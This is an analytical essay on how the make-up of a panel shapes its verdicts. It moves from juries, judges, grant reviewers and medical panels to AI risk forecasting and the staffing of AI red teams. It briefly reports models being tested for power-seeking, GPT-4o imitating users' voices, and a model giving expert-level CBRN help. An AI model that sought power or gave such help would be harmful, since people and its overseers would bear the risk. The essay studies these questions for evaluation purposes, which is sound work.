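Changing a panel's members changes its verdict in the fields where researchers have tested this well, though the size of the effect varies widely. Almost none of the evidence comes from AI. If METR and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about a model, nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from their different staff, because their access, their tests and perhaps the version of the model they saw would also differ. A fair test needs panels that judge comparable cases and whose members differ by chance or by design, and courts create such panels in their ordinary work.

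### Juries and appeal judges

To seat a jury for a felony trial, a Florida court summons a pool of perhaps 27 people, and the lawyers question them and reject some until six jurors and an alternate or two remain. The lawyers choose with the defendant in mind, so comparing seated juries would mix up the jurors' influence with the lawyers' tactics. Comparing pools largely avoids this problem, because who turns up on a given day is close to chance. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson used this variation between pools in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), which covers more than 700 trials in two counties between 2000 and 2010.

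Juries drawn from pools with no black members convicted 81% of black defendants and 66% of white ones. When the pool had at least one black member, juries convicted 71% and 73%, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 16 percentage points for pools with no black members, and a single black person in the pool removed it. Juries convicted white defendants more often when the pool had a black member, so the added people weren't simply lenient.

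The evidence comes from only two counties, and it measures the effect of who was in the jury pool, which differs somewhat from the effect of who sat on the jury. Black candidates in the pool often never reached the jury. They may still have affected who did, because a lawyer who used a challenge on one candidate had one fewer for the rest. Someone checking an AI panel for bias might therefore want to see the list of candidates as well as the list of members.

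Federal appeal courts in the United States offer a far larger sample. A panel of three judges hears most appeals, and the courts assign judges nearly at random, with allowances for things such as holidays and recusals. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) uses the party of the president who nominated each judge as a stand-in for the judge's politics. The published version (Cohen, 2025) covers about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020.

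About half a million cases, of six kinds, had one side that looked weaker, such as a prisoner suing officials or an immigrant facing the government. The weaker side's odds of winning were 55% higher before three Democratic appointees than before three Republican appointees. A 55% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If the weaker side won 20% of its cases before the Republican panel, it would win about 28% before the Democratic one.

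Cohen found differences by party in types of case that make up about 90% of the appeals courts' work, including many with no obvious ideological content. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the appeals court in Washington, had long argued that law rather than politics controls most appeals. The great majority of appeals end 3–0, so even a unanimous verdict can evidently depend partly on who sat on the panel. Judges also moderate one another, but a lone Republican appointee moderated two Democratic colleagues more than a lone Democratic appointee moderated two Republicans.

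Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin saw the same kind of influence in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010). They matched similar cases in 13 areas of law and found a consistent effect of judges' sex only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely than female judges to side with the person alleging discrimination, and male judges who sat with a woman sided with that person more often than those who didn't. The results give little reason to worry about the balance of men and women on panels in the other 12 areas.

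The verdict can also depend on how the panel relates to the person under review. Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied when appeal panels reverse trial judges. According to India Education Diary's *NYU Study Uncovers Rising Partisanship in Federal Circuit Courts of Appeals*, panels of Democratic appointees were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one, and Republican panels were 3.6 points less likely to reverse a fellow Republican.

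Random assignment makes this some of the best evidence on any kind of panel. It shows that the party label matters, but the label is correlated with a judge's age, career and temperament, and the courts do not assign those separately. The correct verdicts are also unknown, and Cohen takes no view on whether Democratic appointees protect weaker parties too much or Republican appointees too little.

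### Grant reviewers who know more and favour their own field

To show that a different panel would have judged better, a researcher needs to know how good the thing being judged turned out to be. The economist Danielle Li found a way to estimate this for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) links almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them.

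A reviewer who works on the same problems as an applicant can tell a good proposal from one that merely sounds good. The same reviewer may also want the field to get more money. Either could explain a high score, but the two have different effects across many applications. Partiality lifts every application in the reviewer's area, good or bad. Expertise spreads them out, because the strong ones gain from a reviewer who can see their strength and the weak ones suffer. In simplified form:

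chance of funding = a + b·x + R·(c + d·x)

Here x is how far an application's quality is above or below average, and R is 1 if an influential reviewer works in the applicant's area and 0 if not. The term c measures partiality and d measures expertise.

In an invented example, weak, average and strong applications have a 15%, 20% and 25% chance of funding when no influential reviewer works in their area, and 14%, 23% and 32% when one does. Favouritism raises the average application's chance by 3 points. Expertise widens the gap between weak and strong applications from 10 points to 18. The weak application's chance still falls by 1 point, because the reviewer can see what is wrong with it.

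The quality of an application was hard to measure, since most applications fail and a rejected project leaves no funded research to examine. But the NIH expected so much preliminary work that applicants often published the research anyway. Li matched application titles to later articles by the same person, kept only articles that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them, and measured quality by their citations.

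R was harder still. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. But scientists tend to cite good work, so a simple comparison of cited and uncited applicants could not separate favouritism from merit. To get around this, Li used the fact that the committees have both "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. If one applicant had been cited by two permanent members and another by two temporary ones, the first had more influential connections but no obvious advantage in merit.

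Each additional permanent member in an applicant's area raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. More than 80% of applicants fail, so the typical increase is only about 0.6 of a percentage point. If a quarter of a standard deviation in quality makes so little difference, either the committees tracked eventual quality rather loosely or citations are a noisy measure of it.

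Related reviewers were also better judges. Li's measure of how well committees picked out good work was more than 50% higher for applicants with at least one permanent member in their area. The American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* plots the published results, and the line linking funding to later citations is visibly steeper for related reviewers. Li estimated that treating these applicants as though they had no related reviewers would have lowered the quality of the research the NIH supports by two to three percent. In the published article, Li (2017) concludes more cautiously, saying only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

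Li's theoretical model also shows when this bargain fails. Suppose that a committee wants to fund any project with an expected quality above 60, and that a reviewer gets a private benefit worth 5 points from seeing the field funded. The reviewer will recommend anything above 55. The committee loses a little on projects between 55 and 60 but gains from the reviewer's more accurate judgment of all the others. Above a certain level of private benefit, though, a sensible committee stops believing the recommendations and can no longer use the reviewer's expertise.

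The numbers could mislead for two reasons. Applicants usually knew who the permanent members were and could request a committee, so some may have sought out a friendly one. Li checked for this by following the same applicants across meetings with different numbers of related reviewers. The second problem is harder to fix, because citations come from the same community of scientists as the reviewers. If scientists in a fashionable field fund one another and then cite one another, their partiality would look like insight. Citations also don't show what happens to people who never apply. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li asking whether researchers who expect bias against their field will put as much effort into their work.

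Closeness can also make reviewers harsher. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied how scores vary with the "intellectual distance" between a proposal and its reviewer. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which the closer reviewers were harsher. This is compatible with closeness making reviewers kinder in other cases, because people who know a subject well see more of a proposal's flaws, and whether they forgive them may depend on what they stand to gain.

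### Doctors rating their own procedures

Medical panels most resemble AI panels. Since the 1980s, groups of doctors have read short descriptions of patients and rated, usually from 1 to 9, how appropriate a given procedure would be. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who do not. People who have to meet a set of performance criteria are more critical of them than others are. Hutchings and Raine found no clear pattern by members' country, and little general evidence that any trait other than specialty mattered.

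Most of the individual studies are small. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared how a panel of nine chiropractors and a nine-member panel of chiropractors and medical doctors rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. The all-chiropractor panel approved of it more often, but both panels rated more uses inappropriate than appropriate, so professional loyalty did not lead the chiropractors to approve most uses. Because there was only one panel of each kind, it is impossible to tell whether the difference came from the panelists' professions or from the particular people chosen.

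In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) divided the members of a single panel by specialty after they had given their ratings. The panel had assessed surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 possible reasons to operate, the three vascular surgeons gave an average appropriateness rating of 5.1, and the other six doctors gave 4.5. The full panel averaged about 4.7, so a panel made up entirely of people like the surgeons would have averaged 0.4 higher. The gap was wider on 221 questions about whether surgery was necessary, where the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the other doctors 5.8.

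Those 782 ratings come from only three surgeons. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, point out that much of the older research counted every rating as a separate observation, which makes results look more certain than they are. Their own study had 346 participants in 20 groups, some with only general practitioners and others with a mix of general practitioners and mental health professionals. Each participant rated 64 scenarios involving treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain.

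Profession made the largest difference. For chronic fatigue, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, relative to their group's median, and rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. Discussion reduced the disagreement only partly. For every point by which someone's first rating exceeded the group's median, their second rating fell by about 0.3. The main weakness is that fewer than 9% of the people invited took part, so the volunteers may not be typical of either profession. Researchers also can't assign people a profession, so differences other than training may explain some of the gap between therapists and general practitioners.

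In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested how much verdicts change when a panel's members change but its mix of specialties stays the same. For each of two procedures, they assembled three panels of nine, drawing members at random from the same lists of nominees. The three coronary panels agreed on which scenarios were inappropriate about 95% of the time, while the three pairs of hysterectomy panels agreed 88%, 70% and 74% of the time.

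Even the 95% figure overstates the method's reliability, because two panels that rarely call anything inappropriate will agree most of the time by chance. If each rated a random 5% of scenarios inappropriate, they would agree on 90.5%. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and for inappropriate use it was about 0.5 for both procedures. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' rules to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, while the share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. A difference between panels can be attributed to their make-up only if it exceeds this background variation, and Coulter's comparison of two panels can't show that it does.

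### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Different people reached the two verdicts. IARC convened 17 scientists, while EFSA started from a draft by German officials, which experts from the member states then reviewed. Campaigners on both sides attributed the disagreement to the choice of experts, usually alleging conflicts of interest.

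But much else differed. IARC considered both pure glyphosate and commercial weedkillers, which mix it with other ingredients, while EFSA judged only the pure substance. IARC used publicly available studies, and EFSA also had unpublished ones from manufacturers. In assessing some of the same animal experiments, IARC gave weight to tumour rates that rose steadily with the dose, while EFSA put more weight on whether any one group of dosed animals differed clearly from the undosed group.

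EFSA's 2015 statement on glyphosate, like IARC's, covered whether the substance can cause cancer at all. Their disagreement therefore owes less than people think to the usual explanation, which is that IARC assesses that question while EFSA assesses whether a substance will cause cancer at realistic doses. In 2017 a European Chemicals Agency committee with different members considered only whether glyphosate can cause cancer, using much the same evidence as EFSA. It reached the same verdict as EFSA and declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. This suggests that evidence and rules explain more of the 2015 split than membership does, though the comparison is far from a controlled test, because EU governments nominated people to both bodies and German authorities drafted both dossiers. Nobody can measure membership's share, because nobody gave EFSA's files to IARC's 17 scientists.

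### Ranking the evidence and applying it to AI

The table lists the studies from best to worst at isolating the effect of membership. Shekelle and colleagues' random draws are cleaner than Li's comparison, but they measure only chance differences between similar panels, so they rank lower as evidence of whether a different mix of people would change the verdict.

| Study | Why the members differed | Can it tell who was right? |
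|---|---|---|
| Cohen, appeal judges | Near-random assignment, about 640,000 decisions | No |
| Anwar and colleagues, juries | Chance make-up of each day's pool, over 700 trials | Only indirectly, from unequal treatment of similar defendants |
| Li, grant reviewers | Permanent or temporary status of related reviewers, almost 100,000 applications | Partly, through citations |
| Shekelle and colleagues, doctors | Random draws from the same lists, six panels | No |
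| Carpenter and colleagues, doctors | Group types set by design, 20 groups | No |
| Coulter, chiropractors | Organisers formed two different panels | No |
| Herrin and colleagues, surgeons | Researchers split one panel afterwards | No |
| IARC and EFSA on glyphosate | Two institutions with different members, evidence and rules | No |

The court results probably understate how much membership matters in AI. Appeal judges work from the trial court's record, and the parties can't add new evidence, so changing the judges changes only how the evidence is interpreted. AI red-teamers create much of the evidence they judge. A different chemist would ask the model different questions, get different answers and score them differently. However, an appeal panel's decision binds the parties, while outside AI assessors mostly advise.

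The medical studies are the closest match in method, since Anthropic's red-teamers also rated written scenarios on a short numerical scale. Medical panels usually had nine members and still disagreed by chance, and Anthropic had only three chemists. If another company's three chemists had rated the same model lower, the difference would have been very weak evidence about either company's choice of people. The medical studies are also less useful for predicting which way specialists will lean, because a surgeon who favours surgery is endorsing a treatment the surgeon provides, and a virologist rating a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

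In the strongest studies, nobody with a stake in the result chooses the panel's members. This makes their estimates trustworthy, but it also means they don't measure what happens when an interested party chooses, as AI developers often do. Suppose a large bench of judges were half Republican and half Democratic. A random draw of three would produce an all-Republican panel one time in eight, while someone free to choose could produce one every time. So deliberately stacking a panel could have a large effect even if chance differences in membership have a modest effect on average. An Indian experiment with environmental auditors comes closer to testing this, although it changed the auditors' pay and supervision as well as who assigned them.

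Li's trade-off also applies to AI. Her results are a reason to avoid rules that exclude everyone close to the work, such as the EU's bar on employees of AI providers joining its scientific panel, because these rules may remove the people who understand the evidence best. The large reservation is that NIH reviewers are partial in different directions. A neurotoxicologist and an immunologist on the same committee each favour their own field and compete for the same money, and the committee averages the scores of all its members, typically 25 to 50 people. Employees of an AI company who assess its model have no such rivals on the panel, and their commercial interests mostly bias them in the same direction.

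Researchers could test the trade-off for AI by asking assessors who work closely with a model, and others who do not, to predict the results of a series of uplift trials on harmless laboratory tasks, then comparing the predictions with the results. Li's pattern would hold if the insiders predicted the differences between trials more accurately than the outsiders did, but their predictions were consistently too low or too high. A panel could then correct for that bias and still use the insiders' knowledge.

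## Do different professions judge AI danger differently?

Views on the pace of AI progress hardly differ by profession, whereas medical specialists tend to favour the procedures they perform. The typical computer scientist, economist, company employee and policy specialist give similar answers, although individuals within each profession disagree enormously. A much wider gap has separated experts on catastrophic risk from superforecasters, who are generalists selected for a record of accurate predictions. These two groups disagreed most over whether AI will kill a large part of humanity.

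### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts, typically people who worked on these threats in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. The rest were superforecasters, most of whom earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting contest. Their record of accuracy was on other subjects, usually over short periods.

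*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts. Each superforecaster group later merged with an expert group, and the two argued before everyone forecast again.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* relays the medians that The Economist reported. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1% and of extinction at 0.38%. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, about six and eight times as high.

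The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, and the discussion lasted four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The superforecasters had heard the case for worry, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain their low estimates.

The tournament also included questions about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compares the forecasts with events. In the first four rows below, the percentages are the probability each group gave to what happened. In the last two rows, they are each group's median forecast.

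| Subject | What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | AI scored well above expectations | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | AI scored well above expectations | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | AI scored well above expectations | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
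| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Both groups thought AI was unlikely to progress as fast as it did. The superforecasters were further off, giving that pace an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. On climate technology, the experts were further off. They expected cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than the superforecasters did, and actual progress fell short of both groups' forecasts. In every row the experts expected more change, which made them more accurate only where change came quickly. Six questions are too few to establish a general rule, but the results are consistent with the idea that people who work on a technology expect it to advance.

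Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so pooling forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue.

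### Biologists, biosecurity experts and a real experiment

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, addresses a question closer than extinction by 2100 to the one a company faces when it tests a new model. It summarises the answers of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk of an epidemic. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

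The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar estimates for this nearer and more specific danger, although the two groups had differed widely on the risk of extinction.

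The experts and superforecasters also made the same mistake about timing. Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants did not expect AI to match top virologists on the virology test until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them by April 2025. The ability to answer long questions about creating biological threats had probably arrived as well. Adding superforecasters to a panel of biologists would therefore not have corrected the error.

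The experts' earlier answers implied that the virology result would multiply their estimate of the risk by about five, but a later survey suggests that people reacted less strongly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, months after o3 had passed the test. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The respondents may well have been different people, so the result doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Still, a company that sets a threshold by asking experts how worried they would be if a model could do something should not assume that a panel will be that worried when the model does it.

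Parry and colleagues mainly wanted to see who could predict the result of an uplift trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and using human cells to produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from mid-2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the LLM group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

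| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they thought nearly a third of novices could do the work without a model. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it is to begin. The virologists' two medians are 10 points apart and the superforecasters' are 8 points apart, so both groups expected a similar boost from the models. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the ranking held in more than three-quarters of the researchers' resampling checks.

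### One panel, four professions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of professions. It covers the panel's first three surveys, whose respondents included 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The organisers wanted experts whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, prominent economists, technical staff at leading companies and researchers at well-known policy institutes.

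Differences between the four professions were small and rarely statistically significant, but individual experts disagreed widely. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 at 60%, but a quarter of the experts said about 30% or less and another quarter said about 81% or more. If an organiser drew three of these experts at random, the panel's median would fall in one of those outer quarters almost one time in three. (This happens when at least two of the three come from the same outer quarter, which has a probability of 10/64 at each end.) The choice of individuals can therefore affect a panel's verdict more than the balance between economists and computer scientists.

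Superforecasters initially expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected even less on most questions. Differences in effort may explain some of this gap, since the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters had caught up with the experts, and on some questions had passed them.

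| Question in 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Change since 2025 in AI's expected impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

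The first three rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts and superforecasters in that survey also gave similar median dates, 2050 and 2047 respectively, for when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

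The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June. Superforecasters thought a serious AI accident or attack was more likely than experts did, which complicates the picture of them as the less worried group. A larger share of superforecasters than experts also expected AI to do good overall. The two views are compatible, since a technology can cause a disaster that kills 50 people and still do more good than harm.

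The same survey reused the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's summary gives these figures for experts as a single group, so it is unclear from them whether the old gap with superforecasters has closed.

One question asked the panel what percentage of its members would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came. The average answer, 23%, at first appeared to be the experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone certain of moderate progress who expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid would give the same answer as someone who thought rapid progress 23% likely. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

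The panel has no separate group for security specialists, although cyberattack is one of the main dangers companies test for. Other recent surveys don't fill this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) compared the views of 69 economists with those of 52 AI industry and policy experts, but on the economy rather than AI danger. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts judged all 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, but this finding is for the group as a whole.

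### Who underestimated AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% by September 2026. That month OpenAI also published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert had given a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027. Deep knowledge of how AI works evidently did not prevent this error. In a December 2024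 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

Todd's ranking deserves some caution. Most of the scored questions depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so someone who misjudged that pace would miss many of them together. Ten such misses are much weaker evidence of poor judgement than ten unrelated ones. Todd's own forecasts are also among those Todd scored, though Todd openly reports the failures, including a 7% chance for the Millennium problem.

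Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests. But forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking, one of the capabilities that danger assessments need to judge accurately.

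Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, a point Todd mentions more briefly. People underestimated what AI could do in tests, judged its wider effects fairly well, and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory trial. The experts and superforecasters therefore err in different directions depending on whether the question is about the model or about what happens when people use it.

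### From capability to catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that whoever predicted AI progress best should also be trusted about its dangers. A forecast of catastrophe has at least two parts, however. If progress is either rapid or slow, then

chance of catastrophe = p × r + (1 − p) × s

where p is the chance of rapid progress, r is the chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid, and s is the chance if it is slow.

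The panel's median estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. On those figures, someone who thinks rapid progress 20% likely would put the total risk at 3.6%, and someone who thinks it 80% likely would put it at 8.4%. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI therefore has good reason to become more worried. But test scores are mainly evidence about how likely rapid progress is. They are weak evidence on whether the risk under rapid progress is 10%, 1% or 50%, because that depends on who tries to misuse the models, whether safeguards hold and how governments respond. For example, a mathematics benchmark can't settle whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, as some panel members argued in their written comments.

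The tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. In the laboratory survey, the 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. The middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold spread.

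Waiting for events won't quickly show which forecasters are more accurate either. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one is then 97% by the first estimate and 86% by the second. If those ten years passed without one, an observer who began by trusting the experts equally would favour the first by only 53 to 47.

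### Knowledge, habit or prior concern

If experts worry more because they know more, they should predict developments in their field better than outsiders do, and their arguments should persuade outsiders. The tournament's experts did assign higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. But months of argument barely changed the superforecasters' views on extinction, and the virologists did worst on a question about laboratory work. Knowledge probably explains part of the early disagreement over AI's pace, but it seems a poor explanation for the eightfold gap over extinction.

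Habits of reasoning about rare events explain more. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar events have happened, which for human extinction gives a very low estimate. This would make them less alarmed than experts about catastrophes in general, as they were in the tournament. It would also shrink the difference for less extreme events, which fits the 2026 question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, where superforecasters gave the higher figure. Habit alone does not explain why the tournament's gap was widest on AI, though AI is also the threat with the least history to start from.

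Estimates of very small probabilities are sensitive to wording. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about existential risk, the median estimate dropped from 5% to one in 15 million when they phrased the question differently. Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to wording, but a difference between 0.38% and 3% could still partly reflect how people turn a vague sense of "very unlikely" into a number.

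Some experts may also have worried about AI before they studied it. People who fear an AI catastrophe have a strong reason to study it, while those who find the idea far-fetched usually work on something else. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat.

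The later panel had a similar imbalance. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reduced these respondents' weight to match their share of the invitation list, the overall results hardly changed. This is reassuring about the panel's forecasts of progress, which made up most of those early surveys, but less so about catastrophe, where prior concern should matter most. Reweighting also can't correct for who enters the field, because everyone on the invitation list was already in it.

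Comparing the two projects suggests that the choice of participants affects the estimate. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The more broadly recruited panel put it at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so even its rapid-progress estimate was lower. The projects were four years apart and much else changed in that time, but AI advanced faster than expected, which should have raised the later estimates. Selecting people directly for their opinions produces far larger gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the group chosen for their concern about AI put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

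Researchers could separate prior concern from knowledge by surveying students before they choose a specialism and again some years later. If those who go into AI safety were already much more worried than their classmates, selection would explain much of the gap. If their worry grew mainly during training, knowledge or the influence of colleagues would be the better explanation. Meanwhile, an organiser who wants a balanced panel would learn more from asking candidates how high they currently think the risk is than from asking what they studied.

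## Do red teams find different dangers when their members differ?

Red teams probably find different dangers when their members differ, mainly because organisers recruit people to test particular areas. Six virologists will spend their time on viruses and may well miss the model's worst weakness if it is in chemistry. Researchers have better evidence about how people grade AI output. Raters of the same output disagree a great deal, but their age, sex, ethnicity and culture explain only a small part of the disagreement.

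### The sponsor's first guess

Organisers of a red team have to guess where the dangers lie before they recruit its members. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI lists the areas it wants to test and then picks people to match. Internal teams usually choose the first areas, because they have seen the early test results and know what the developers expect of the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural science, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it prioritised misinformation and bias, which gave it less reason to recruit a chemist.

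Outside testers can add to the list of dangers once they start work, sometimes by finding problems that are new to the company. The people who tested GPT-4o's speech found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. Because the testers had a range of voices and accents, their recordings also helped OpenAI build tests of how the model handles different speakers.

If a company's first guess about its model's dangers is wrong, it is hard to correct. CSET points out that a company's predictions about its model's effects influence who joins the red team, which scenarios they test and what the company does with the results. Suppose a company thinks chemical risk is negligible and hires no chemists. It will then receive few reports of chemical problems, and it may take that as confirmation. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule weaknesses out. CSET also warns that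 testers may not resemble the people they are standing in for, whether ordinary users or highly skilled attackers.

One missing specialist matters more in a search than in a vote. In an invented example, a chemist has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw and a biologist has a 5% chance. If the testers work independently, six biologists will find it 26% of the time, because

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

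Replacing one of the six biologists with a chemist raises the chance of finding the danger to 54%, while doubling the team to twelve biologists raises it to only 46%. If the team were instead a panel that averaged its members' scores, the chemist would have one-sixth of the influence.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of field can matter when testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The model under test gave the most worrying help on radiological risks and the least on biological ones. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of conversations as expert-level instruction, depending on the field. A company that had recruited only biologists would have seen only the least worrying results. Some of that range may come from differences between the experts, though. If biologists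 grade more strictly than radiation specialists, the model will look weaker in biology than it is.

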